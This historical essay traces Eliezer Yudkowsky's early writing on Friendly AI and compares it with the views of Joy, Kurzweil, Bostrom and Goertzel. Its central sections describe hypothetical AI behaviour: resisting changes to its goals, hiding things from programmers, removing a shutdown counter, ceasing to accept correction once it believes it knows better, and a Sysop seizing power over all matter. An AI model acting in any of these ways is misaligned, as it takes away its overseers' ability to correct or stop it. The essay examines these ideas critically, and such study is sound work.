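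The Institute's public message changed more slowly. On 1 October, Yudkowsky (2002) announced in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* that the Institute had replaced its outdated introduction to the Singularity. One new page was called "Why Work Toward the Singularity", and twelve short introductory articles covered subjects including Friendly AI.

### The thought about Brian Atkins

Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind in a series of blog posts in late September 2008, which are now on LessWrong. He referred to his earlier selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2000", and treated them as examples of how an intelligent person can stay wrong for a long time.

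In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2000 he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right. He then realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His first answer was that in a meaningless world it would not be right to respect their preference, because nothing would be right. But he saw that these people would still have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their preference. That conflict could prevent his project from succeeding even if life did have meaning.

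Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute and probably did not want to die. He felt that someone who helps out of altruism should not have reason to regret it. He did not consider keeping quiet, partly because he expected people to find him out, perhaps with a reliable lie detector. So he began working out how to write a "backup" morality into an AI.

On this account, Yudkowsky began because he wanted to be fair to his supporters and to repair what looked like a small hole in an otherwise perfect theory, not because he was afraid of what a superintelligence would do. In 2008 he thought that his reasons had hardly mattered. The work was his first attempt to describe a morality precisely enough to program it, and it gradually made morality less mysterious to him.

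### Why a little doubt changed nothing

According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky still regarded Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. Having the plan made it easier for him to doubt his old theory, because its failure would no longer mean the end of the world. He could admit a 10% chance that he was wrong, and later a 20% chance. But he kept his old strategy and found new arguments for it. In 2008, he thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything at once.

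An example with invented numbers shows why gradual doubt had so little effect. Suppose war has a 10% chance of coming first if the builders hurry, and a 50% chance if they wait until their AI is Friendly. Suppose also that a hurried AI turns out well only if the old theory is right, and a Friendly one always does. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, hurrying gives a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of a good outcome, while waiting gives 50%. At 20% doubt, hurrying still gives 72%. Waiting is better only when the doubt passes about 44%.

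Yudkowsky's criticism of his earlier self is therefore a little harsh, if his estimate of the odds of war was about right. But he had never had much evidence for that estimate, and finding a new danger on one side of the comparison was a good reason to check the other side too.

### The end of the old view

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky finally gave up his old view when he understood the idea of an optimization process. He was writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forces a certain outcome to occur. If the outcome is C, then B, which leads to C, must also occur, and so must A, which leads to B. The effect has no mind, but it steers the future, as human intelligence and natural selection also do. Comparing the three, he saw that each narrows the future to a small part of what is possible.

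The word "goal" had misled Yudkowsky because it makes people imagine someone who wants something and might reconsider. He now pictured a superintelligence as a physical process that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the ones that rank highest by some measure, without evaluating whether the outcome is worthwhile. Its makers could choose any measure, and it would steer the future accordingly.

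He then reexamined the AI he had designed in the 1990s, which was supposed to start without goals of its own. Computing power and energy help with almost any goal, so the AI would collect them. If it never worked out by pure logic what to use them for, it would keep collecting, and people's atoms would be as useful to it as any others. He concluded that the design would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

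A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and that there was no evidence that a mind becomes one as it modifies itself. Yudkowsky agreed that human beings are not good optimizers. The objection limits what can be predicted from the idea about superintelligences in general, but it does not support the old optimism, which required every sufficiently intelligent mind to find good goals.

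In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002. Until then he had believed that the Singularity could not go wrong if humanity survived long enough to reach it. Now he thought that even the most careful project in the world could kill everyone. He decided that he had to say "I'm not ready", stop planning to write code, and not proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

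### Where memory and the documents differ

The recollections match the documents on the main course of events. In both, Friendly AI begins in 2000 as a precaution, and in 2001 Yudkowsky is still in a hurry, opposed to bans and eager to start programming. But he wrote in 2008 that he could not stand to read his old work and was not sure what order the events had happened in, "let alone what year". He seems to have relied mostly on memory, and the documents contradict it in several places.

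In the 2008 account, the thought that started everything just occurs to him. But Fabulich and Bostrom had pressed very similar points on him in 1999, and he had even said he would be happy with Bostrom's default of respect for human rights. Perhaps he remembered taking the objection seriously but forgot where he had heard it.

He also recalled that his early strategies had assumed progress towards superintelligence to be "a pure good without a hint of danger". But his writing from 1998 shows that he saw the danger and was prepared to accept humanity's death for the sake of something better. By 2008 he may have found this harder to remember or explain than a failure to notice the risk.

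A smaller difference concerns why Yudkowsky gave up the open-source project. In 2008 he described this as the one sensible change he made after realising that AI could be dangerous. In the note he attached to the plan, his reason was that a private team might be able to do the job more cheaply.

*Creating Friendly AI*, however, has a much more alarmed tone than a contingency plan for an unlikely event would need. Its glossary describes an AI that turns all the matter in the universe into computers because somebody asked it to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2001 he did not know whether a superintelligence could do something so pointless. He may have described the disaster before he fully believed in it, as people do when they write safety manuals. But the 2008 posts are also meant to teach readers to admit mistakes promptly, and that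 lesson works better if the author was slow to admit his own, so he may have exaggerated the delay.

### Dating the third step

The first step, insurance, came in the summer of 2000, probably no earlier than July if Atkins was already paying for the Institute when Yudkowsky thought of him. By September, Yudkowsky was defending default goals and had started his subpaper. The second step came between April 2001, when he titled the draft's opening chapter "Design requirements of Friendliness", and February 2002, when he made Friendliness part of the definition of a seed AI.

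The third step is harder to date, because the only direct evidence for late 2002 is Yudkowsky's memory. One commenter on the 2008 posts thought the step had mostly happened a year earlier, and remembered the relief of seeing *Creating Friendly AI* appear in "late 2000 or early 2001". That date is a little too early for the public draft, and the commenter may have been remembering the second step.

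Another commenter quoted a message of 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would need at least $100 million a year. Meanwhile, he wrote, "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting more powerful. The commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his change of mind. He could have written it at either time, because someone who fears that an unFriendly AI will kill everyone has at least as much reason to worry about faster computers as someone who wants to build an AI before a war.

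The Institute's next steps support Yudkowsky's date. In April 2003 he told supporters that it needed extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. The Institute also cancelled Flare that year. Neither step proves that he had changed his mind about Friendliness, but someone ready to build an AI as soon as the money arrived would not usually start by writing a book on rationality.

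His published theory took longer to change. In May 2003 Yudkowsky replied to Bill Hibbard, a critic who thought the Institute had overlooked the importance of politics in making AI safe, and they were still disputing the 2001 documents. A year later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what Friendliness is and remarked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than Friendly AI. The idea he remembered as decisive was therefore part of his theory by May 2004.

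The Institute's description of itself changed last. As late as April 2004, the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) quoted it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The purpose on its tax returns stayed the same until 2007, when it became developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and supporting research in the field. In 2010 the Institute put the theory of safe self-improving AI first. In 2013, under its new name, it adopted the aim of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and promised to build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary".

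## Friendly AI as a design in 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky tried to design an AI that would still benefit people after it became far more intelligent than they are. The book is mostly a long argument about what such an AI should believe about its own goals, with some diagrams, a few worked probabilities and almost no code. He expected the programmers to make mistakes, including moral ones, so he cared less about giving the AI a perfect list of values than about making it able and willing to repair an imperfect one.

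### Ground rules

A design for Friendly AI must not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing anything false. Such a trick might work for a while, but would fail once the AI was clever enough to see through it. The designer must also assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force.

Yudkowsky called these assumptions "conservative" in the way that an engineer is conservative when overdesigning a bridge. A cautious designer plans for an AI that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, can build its own nanotechnology and could hide its thoughts, even though a cautious forecaster might expect AI to improve slowly. The designer should also assume that the programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors. An AI that stays Friendly under these conditions should be safe to run a city's traffic, but running traffic safely would prove little about whether a superintelligence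 would stay Friendly.

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. "Content" is what the AI should do in a particular case, "acquisition" is how it learns this, and "structure" is what makes it want to learn. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, because nobody could build a very intelligent machine without first solving the general problem of learning. This may understate the job, because a machine can check what it learns about bridges against real bridges but must rely mostly on what people tell it about right and wrong.

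For content, his working assumption was that the AI should respect what each individual wants. It should try to fulfil people's requests and should not cause them pain, death or alteration against their will.

### Friendliness and docility

Good had asked for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who had to restrain an AI had already failed: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

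He illustrated the difference with crossing a street. In stories about genies and golems, the servant often carries out orders to the letter, with terrible results. But a person who decides to cross a street does not worry about misreading the decision and paving the street over, because the decision came from their own purposes. He wanted the AI to have the purposes behind people's wishes, so that it would arrive at the same wishes itself.

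He also argued that people fear a rebellion because they imagine an AI with human instincts. Humans evolved in tribes, where people often benefited from resenting the chief and trying to replace him. An AI has no such history and would not resent its makers unless somebody built resentment into it. That is a good reply to films about AI rebellion, but an AI can be dangerous without resenting anyone. He himself pointed out that a wide range of goals would give an AI reason to become more powerful, and perhaps to turn the solar system into computers.

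Yudkowsky gave up the idea of control but kept safeguards. Radiation might flip a bit in the AI's memory and make a later version unFriendly by the present one's standards, so a Friendly AI should want protection against this as much as its programmers do. Yudkowsky called this agreement "unity of will". According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, it requires people to drop their adversarial attitude and stop expecting the AI to favour itself. A Friendly AI would help to design safeguards that a docile machine would only tolerate, although a machine that was only pretending to be Friendly might help too.

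### One goal at the top

Yudkowsky distinguished supergoals, which a mind wants for their own sake, from subgoals, which it wants only because of what they lead to. His AI would have only one supergoal, Friendliness. It would want to improve itself, for example, only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good.

The value of a subgoal is the value of what it leads to, multiplied by the chance of it leading there. In one of his examples, an outcome is worth 14.81 units and an event has an 83% chance of bringing it about, so the event is worth 12.29. If the outcome's value drops to 10.06, the event's value drops to 8.35. Friendliness therefore never has to overrule the AI's other desires, because the AI has no reason to want to improve itself, for example, if doing so would harm people.

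This was his answer to the scenario in which an AI destroys the solar system to solve the Riemann hypothesis. A Friendly AI would want the proof only because somebody had asked for it, so killing that person would defeat the purpose. The disaster happens if programmers make the proof a supergoal, because the AI then loses the context of the request, including the fact that nobody wants the proof badly enough to kill six billion people for it.

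Even an AI with the right supergoal could cause a disaster by not looking far enough ahead. He compared this to dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window without checking the pavement. His remedy was to have the AI first check quickly how much an action would affect, for instance by weight, and then think much harder about actions with large effects.

Some people worried that such an AI would be too practical to be curious. Yudkowsky answered with a calculation. Suppose the programmers tell the AI, with 98% confidence, that curiosity leads to a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries. After 1,694 failures in a row, the AI would still be 90% sure that they were right, and its confidence would fall to 10% only after 6,086. A subgoal can therefore be as persistent as a human drive, as long as the programmers tell the AI beforehand that it will usually fail.

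### What programmers say as evidence

A young AI cannot work out for itself that curiosity is useful, so the programmers have to tell it. In this design, the AI treats what they type as evidence, much like an instrument reading. It compares how likely they would be to type a statement if it were true with how likely they would be to type it if it were false.

The programmers therefore gain nothing by exaggerating. If one in five of the statements they call 99% certain turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn that "99%" means 80%. Deliberate lies are worse, because someone who lies about one thing may also lie about how to detect lies. So a single serious lie could lead the AI to doubt nearly everything it has learned from that person.

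The arrangement is partly circular, because the AI's belief that the programmers are reliable also comes from the programmers. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could remove this circularity, but did not think it was fatal. The AI could test many of the programmers' statements, and if they kept proving true, it would have good reason to trust the rest. This works well for claims about curiosity but less well for moral claims, because a person can be right about every fact the AI can test and still have bad values.

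### Injunctions

An injunction is a rule that the AI follows even when doing so seems pointless. People who always leave for the airport half an hour early usually waste that time, but missing a flight would be much worse. An ethical injunction has no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason.

Yudkowsky's main example was a rule against hiding anything from the programmers. A young AI might come up with what looks like an excellent argument for hiding something. But if nine out of ten AIs that come up with such an argument have made an error, the argument is mostly a sign that something has gone wrong, and the AI should report it to the programmers.

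He did not think calling a rule unbreakable would make it stronger. Dieters need a firm rule about cookies because they want to eat them. His AI would have no such desire, so all it would learn from the injunction is the calorie count. For the same reason, an injunction is little use against an AI that has already stopped being Friendly. It mainly helps a sound AI and its programmers guard against faulty versions that might come later.

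A very intelligent AI ought to drop some of these rules eventually, but a young AI cannot trust its own judgement that it is intelligent enough to do so. He proposed letting the AI set a rule aside once it had superhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He thought this was probably safe because an AI would not share the human tendency toward self-flattery. But a mind without that tendency can still overrate itself because it does not know what it is missing.

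### A goal that might be wrong

The design's central idea is external reference semantics. The AI treats its stated goal as a possibly inaccurate description of something outside itself.

Yudkowsky compared three ways for an AI to understand its aim. It might try to satisfy whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness", but then it could succeed by replacing the contents with something easier to satisfy. It might instead aim at the current description of Friendliness, which stops it from cheating but gives it a reason to protect that description from programmers who want to improve it. Or it might aim at whatever the description is meant to describe, in which case it has a strong reason to accept a better description and still has no reason to cheat.

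He gave figures for how such an AI would learn. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its current description of the goal is right. It also has some idea of how the programmer would respond in either case:

| Programmer's response | Chance if the description is right | Chance if it is wrong | AI's new estimate that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is right | 80% | 1% | 99.86% |
| Says it is wrong | 0.01% | 90% | 0.10% |
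| Says nothing | 19.99% | 9% | 95.24% |

Suppose the programmer says that the description is wrong. Bayes' rule compares the two ways in which this could have happened:

1. The description is right and the programmer is mistaken. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.0001, or 0.00009.
2. The description is wrong and the programmer has noticed. The chance of this is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.
3. The new probability that the description is right is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.09), or about 0.001.

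One sentence has reduced the AI's confidence from 90% to 0.1% because the AI thinks the programmer would almost never reject a correct description. If the AI expected programmers to reject correct descriptions 10% of the time, the same sentence would reduce its confidence only to 50%.

An AI would respond differently if the description of its goal were the goal itself. Suppose it has three goals and a programmer wants to remove one. If the AI prevents this, its future self will pursue all three, but if it allows the change, its future self will pursue only two. Judged by its current goals, pursuing all three is better, so it tries to stop the programmer. It learns from the programmer's objection only that somebody is about to interfere.

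The uncertain AI also has a reason to ask questions. Suppose it does not know whether Friendliness means X or Y, and would have a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asked but only 50% if it guessed. Asking is better whichever answer is right, so the AI can see the value of correction before it knows what the correction will be.

Uncertainty about goals is not enough by itself. Yudkowsky showed this with an imaginary programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, after which the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. A version with a fixed goal ignores all protests. Another version has learned that its real goal is to satisfy the programmer, so it plans to rewire the programmer's brain to maximize satisfaction. A more advanced version accepts that it has misunderstood, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. Only the last version asks before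 acting, because it remembers having got its goals wrong before.

### Where moral beliefs come from

The AI that planned to rewire its programmer had mistaken the programmer's approval for what the programmer approved of. To avoid this mistake, an AI needs some idea of why people make the moral judgements they do. Yudkowsky called the causes of these judgements shapers. A shaper might be a principle such as equality, or something deeper, such as the expectation that anyone who wants special treatment should justify it.

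He imagined someone proposing that an AI should give half as much weight to the wishes of people whose surnames end in "p". Most people would ask why. If told that this group is responsible for 90% of all mime performances, they could reply that this is false, or that it does not justify the penalty. An AI that had learned these reasons could also reject the same proposal for surnames ending in "q", whereas one that had only memorised the verdict would be no better prepared for it.

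Knowing the reasons also lets the AI correct mistakes. He described a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both parties ultimately want fewer accidents. Suppose a programmer from this planet tells an AI that people should drive on the left, but accident figures show that driving on the right is safer. The AI can keep the programmer's concern for safety, replace the false belief, and reach a conclusion the programmer had rejected.

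A programmer might feel sure that something is wrong but be unable to explain why, or might give a bad argument for it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to mark such a judgement as an anchor. If the argument failed, the AI would suppose that there might be a better reason and look for it, rather than simply drop the judgement.

An AI that learns its morality from a few programmers might also inherit their quirks. To prevent this, he wanted it to rely on what humans have in common. He expected that if everyone's preferences were combined, selfishness would mostly cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours a different person, while altruism would add up. He compared the result to a laser beam, which is bright because its light waves are in step.

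This probably works for simple selfishness, but it may not work for prejudices that most people share. If nearly everyone cares little about animals, for example, adding up their preferences will not make the AI care more. He could reply that people would care more if they reasoned better, and he did want the AI to correct faulty reasoning. But the AI would then need to know which reasoning is faulty, and people do not entirely agree about that either.

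### Mistakes in the AI's own making

The programmers might make a mistake that no change to the list of goals could fix. For example, they might give the AI a goal system that cannot represent some kinds of error. Yudkowsky's answer was causal validity semantics, in which the AI regards itself as the result of a causal chain running from human purposes through the programmers' decisions to its own code. If something interfered along the way, the AI tries to restore what the programmers were trying to make.

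A typing error is the simplest case. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen will delete the "q" because it was unintended. A programmer could teach the AI the same idea by typing "You have been Fierndly", noticing the mistake and correcting it. The AI learns that keystrokes come from an intention and can fail to match it. Later it could learn that an intention may come from a false belief, and eventually that a whole theory of Friendly AI may be mistaken. If somebody then wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI should be able to rebuild itself to follow that book.

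He based this on a rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. A goal caused by stray radiation would have no validity, so the AI should discard it. But every cause has an earlier cause, going back to a time before minds or purposes existed. If nothing was valid then, the rule implies that nothing has been valid since.

He knew about this problem and admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part". He observed that a rule that invalidates everything also invalidates itself, so nobody has a reason to follow it. He proposed instead what he called renormalization, in which the AI uses its whole philosophy to judge each part, as people do when they reconsider their beliefs. Such a system can remove an odd goal that conflicts with everything else, but it is much less likely to notice an error that runs through the whole philosophy, because the standards it would use to find the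 error contain it too.

### In case of a sudden takeoff

The more advanced parts of the design are useless to an AI too simple to understand them, and an AI might begin improving rapidly before its programmers had finished. Yudkowsky pointed out that when rapid improvement becomes possible depends on computing power and programming skill, not on how much the AI has learned about Friendliness.

He thought researchers had already taken a small risk of this kind with Lenat's program Eurisko, which could improve its own rules of thumb. Physicists working on the atomic bomb had taken seriously a chance of about three in a million that it would ignite the atmosphere, and had written a paper to rule it out. As far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk from Eurisko.

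His emergency safeguard was a counter. Suppose an AI normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself in a day:

1. The counter goes up with every improvement, and the programmers reset it when they have looked at the AI and are satisfied.
2. At 50,000 unchecked improvements, the AI stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers.
3. At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts itself down.
4. At 51,050, a separate piece of code shuts it down if it has not already done so.

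The counter has to work after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. It would still miss an AI that became superintelligent in fewer than 50,000 steps, or one that made a few very large improvements. He recommended it anyway because it was easy to implement and would also be useful in ordinary work, where programmers would not want a program to change beyond recognition overnight.

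A more intelligent AI would notice the counter and might remove it, so the counter would work only if the AI agreed with its purpose. The programmers could explain that an AI that changes too much without guidance may become unFriendly, which gives a Friendly AI a reason to wait for them. He called such a pause a controlled ascent. He did not expect it to be long or pleasant, and he wrote that the thought of so much unformed potential was enough to send him "screaming into the night".

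### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

If everything went well, the first superintelligence would become what Yudkowsky called a Transition Guide. It would develop nanotechnology and the technologies that followed, and see people safely through the Singularity. It would also have to decide how much of the future it should determine. Yudkowsky believed that power corrupts only minds that evolved as human minds did. If that was right, he thought, the Guide should acquire as much power as it could, as quickly as possible.

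He expected the Transition Guide to create or become a Sysop, short for "system operator", the person who runs a computer system. The Sysop would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. Nobody could kill, hurt or alter another person without permission, just as nobody today can break a law of physics. Otherwise people could do as they liked. Someone who disliked interference might never notice the Sysop until they tried to build a laser and aim it at a neighbour's house, and got an "illegal operation" error.

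He imagined that everyone alive would get to choose between staying on Earth and uploading their mind, with a six-billionth of the solar system to live in. The poor would do as well as the rich, because a superintelligence with nanotechnology would not care how many "green pieces of paper" anyone had.

His argument for a single Sysop began with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in many independent communities. If every new superintelligence founded its own community, he reasoned, one of them would eventually be an aggressor. If the communities had perfect defences, an aggressor could not conquer its neighbours, but nobody could stop a cruel ruler from torturing trillions of minds in private.

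A Sysop would prevent both only if it was itself Friendly. It would replace many risks with one, which is a large improvement if that risk is no greater than each of the others. But nobody could correct a flawed Sysop, whereas independent communities might protect some people from the mistakes of others.

Yudkowsky did not think the programmers should settle the question. He expected a Friendly superintelligence to judge the danger of relying on one powerful mind better than he could, since this is largely a matter of fact. That is reasonable if the AI is sound, but if it is not, people would be relying on an unsound AI to decide whether it can be trusted with unlimited power.

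### How much optimism was left

By 2001, Yudkowsky no longer thought that builders could leave an AI's goals alone and expect a good result. He was now optimistic only on the demanding condition that builders gave the AI a concern for others, a distrust of its own excuses and the means to recognise mistakes.

But he still relied heavily on the AI's intelligence to work out what was right. In 1998 he had predicted that an AI would discard any arbitrary goal as it improved itself. In 2001 he still expected it to reject arbitrary additions, but now by judging them against a philosophy that had begun with human beings. He hoped that different teams would end up with the same AI, so that the programmers' only real choice would be whether to make it Friendly. He even thought that a teacher who answered the AI's moral questions on gut instinct might succeed, if the AI was good enough at learning.

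He had little evidence that moral views would converge. He guessed that at least 95% of people would agree that it is unFriendly to exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis. They probably would, but people who agree on that may still disagree about whether anyone should upload their mind, or whether a Sysop should exist. He allowed for some disagreement, as long as anyone's potential loss from it was tiny compared with everyone's gain.

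He also still did not require the risk of failure to be close to zero. He was willing to proceed if waiting for a better design would reduce that risk only slightly compared with the danger of a nanotechnological war or someone else's unFriendly AI in the meantime. By his own later account, he gave up this way of thinking only in late 2002.

### When the AI knows better

The most serious weakness of the design is that the AI accepts correction only while it thinks people know something it does not. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence could eventually predict everything its programmers might say, so it would learn nothing new from them. He called this point the Bayesian Boundary. Beyond it, he expected the AI to do what the programmers would have told it to "for valid reasons".

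The AI has to decide which reasons are valid, so the programmer's objection in the earlier example can lose its effect. Suppose the AI is again 90% sure that its description of the goal is right, and a programmer says that it is wrong. But the AI has now studied human psychology, and expects the programmer to object 90% of the time whether the description is right or wrong, because people find the plan frightening. The chance that the description is right and the programmer objects is 0.9 × 0.9, and the chance that it is wrong and the programmer objects is 0.1 × 0.9. The AI applies Bayes' rule as correctly as before and remains exactly 90% sure.

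He saw nothing wrong with the beginnings of this attitude. A young AI, he wrote, might reasonably think that its programmers were mistaken because of some evolved bias, and go along with them only because it was young and might be wrong. If the AI is right, its later independence lets it overcome its makers' errors. If it has misunderstood what their statements are evidence of, it will stop listening to them before they have corrected the misunderstanding. The same design feature produces both results, and the programmers cannot tell beforehand which they will get.

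It is also far from clear that anyone could have built the AI he described. He explained in English how it should think about intentions, reasons and mistakes, but not how to represent any of these in a program. This did not trouble him much in 2001. He said he usually distrusted mathematics, and thought any kind of thinking simple enough to formalise was too simple to contribute much to intelligence. He did call his conclusion about moral reasoning "very tentative", because it was only a few months old.

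Three years later, Yudkowsky had changed his emphasis. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he wrote that Friendly AI needed a precisely specified target that would stay the same while the AI rewrote itself, and that the hard part was finding a kind of target that would not automatically wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He warned that programmers might keep a target stable without understanding what it would make the AI do. The warning applies to his own earlier design, in which an AI could learn the wrong meaning of "Friendliness" and pursue it faithfully.

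Yudkowsky's 2004 essay replaced his earlier account of Friendliness with coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. He no longer assumed that they would agree. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to work out, he wanted the attempt to fail "visibly and safely".

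## Other answers to the danger: Joy, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Goertzel

Other technologists besides Yudkowsky were rethinking superintelligence around 2000. Ben Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", and Yudkowsky put this endorsement at the front, but Goertzel doubted that the book's central proposal would work. Nick Bostrom cited the book in 2003, when he argued that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. Bill Joy, who came to the subject through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, proposed giving up the dangerous technologies altogether. Kurzweil still expected a good outcome, in which people merge with their machines.

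### Joy's case for giving up

Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had spent his career designing software and chips without feeling that he was working on an intelligent machine. But he came to expect that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought was enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

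Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book that quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski described people leaving more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in this passage. He found support for it in Moravec's *Robot*, which compares robots to the North American mammals that reached South America and wiped out almost all the marsupials there. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could pay.

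Both scenarios could happen without any machine wanting to harm anyone, so one well-designed AI would prevent them only if it was powerful enough to restrain everyone else's machines.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, was most afraid of self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered virus or a nanomachine might make copies of itself. Atomic bombs had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies might require only knowledge. A small group, or even one person, could then cause a catastrophe. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%.

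Joy considered leaving Earth, but this would abandon most of its people, and the dangers might follow those who left. Drexler had suggested protecting the biosphere with an immune system of nanomachines, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere itself, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

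Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993. The Americans had realised that others could easily copy such weapons once someone had made the great effort to create them. He wanted a similar but much larger verification system for the new technologies, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He admitted that verification would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons, because atomic tests release radioactivity that others can measure, and because companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary commercial purposes.

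Joy's precedent is weaker than he made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Joy also did not specify which research would have to stop. A ban on machines that copy themselves would not have affected most of the computer industry, but a ban on faster computers would have covered his own work.

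### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Joy in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. He objected first to the word "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could much more easily end world hunger. He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to halt the progress of computing to first get every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

He also thought that a ban on a technology such as cloning could work by keeping it rare, but a ban on AI would have to stop anyone from ever inventing it, because a single self-improving AI could transform the world.

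A ban that only partly worked would, in his view, be worse than none. Part of his reasoning concerned computing power:

1. As computers become more powerful, building an AI takes less intelligence.
2. Working out how to make an AI Friendly takes as much intelligence as before.
3. With the computers of 2001, building an AI was the harder of the two, so anyone able to do it could probably also make it Friendly.
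4. If a ban delays AI while computers keep improving, less able people will eventually be able to build one without being able to make it Friendly.

He expected AI to come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually somebody might create an AI by accident.

This is his best argument against relinquishment, but it assumes that nobody can slow down the computers. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, mentioned that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion. A government can find such a factory far more easily than a hacker's basement. The argument also leaves out that people could use the extra time to think about how to make AIs Friendly, which a law against building them need not prevent. Yudkowsky feared that in practice the public would condemn both kinds of work.

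He suspected that fear distorts people's judgement of the odds. Someone in a panic, he wrote, may prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, with a 5% chance of facing none, to the certainty of a 20% risk. The first choice, relinquishment, is worse because its total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. But in his example relinquishment nearly always fails, and fails disastrously. If it worked half the time and otherwise left a 30% risk, the total would be 15%, making it the safer choice.

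He also rejected regulation. He thought politicians would probably demand unbreakable rules like Asimov's and treat an AI's ability to question its own goals as a loophole. Even the right theory would be hard to enforce, he argued, just as it would be hard to enforce a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into well-organised parts. Such a law could only force programmers who don't understand the idea to write code that looks modular.

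He argued that a review board could help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and that it would hold back all the others. He meant this as an objection, but the condition is not hard to meet. If one careless project could exterminate humanity, a board that stopped the worst projects might well be worth the trouble it caused the rest.

Yudkowsky preferred selective support, meaning choosing which technology should come first and helping to develop it. Its great practical advantage is that even a few supporters do some good, whereas a ban does little until a government adopts it. But it does nothing to stop a careless project, so the careful one has to finish first. By 2023, when he called for a shutdown of AI development, Yudkowsky was much closer to Joy's position than to selective support.

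### Kurzweil and the merger

Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", though Kurzweil added that people had always accused him of optimism. Kurzweil took the dangers more seriously than that joke suggests, and he quoted Kaczynski's warning in his own book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). But in the same book he predicted that by 2099 there would no longer be a clear distinction between humans and computers.

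In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045. He expected people to put tiny machines into their brains and do more and more of their thinking with them. A superintelligence would then reflect human values because it would have grown out of human beings, and it would not be a rival species.

Kurzweil did not think engineering could guarantee that a superintelligent AI would be safe, since a greater intelligence can always find a way around the safeguards of a lesser one. He discussed Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, but his main advice was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in present society, so that future minds would inherit them. He also trusted a free market to introduce new technology in small steps that people could accept or refuse. He opposed Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research, but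 was willing to give up narrow parts of them, such as nanomachines that can replicate in the natural environment.

So Kurzweil's condition was for society as a whole to meet, mostly by continuing to behave decently. He did not require AI builders to solve a particular problem first. That makes him nearly an unconditional optimist about AI, though not about nanotechnology.

The merger protects people only if it happens in time. By Kurzweil's own dates, a separate computer would reach human level in 2029, before the artificial part of people's thinking overtook the biological part. If that computer improved itself quickly, its goals would matter long before anyone had merged with it. Later, once the artificial part of a mind does nearly all the thinking, the person's values depend mainly on how somebody designed that part, which is the problem the merger was meant to avoid.

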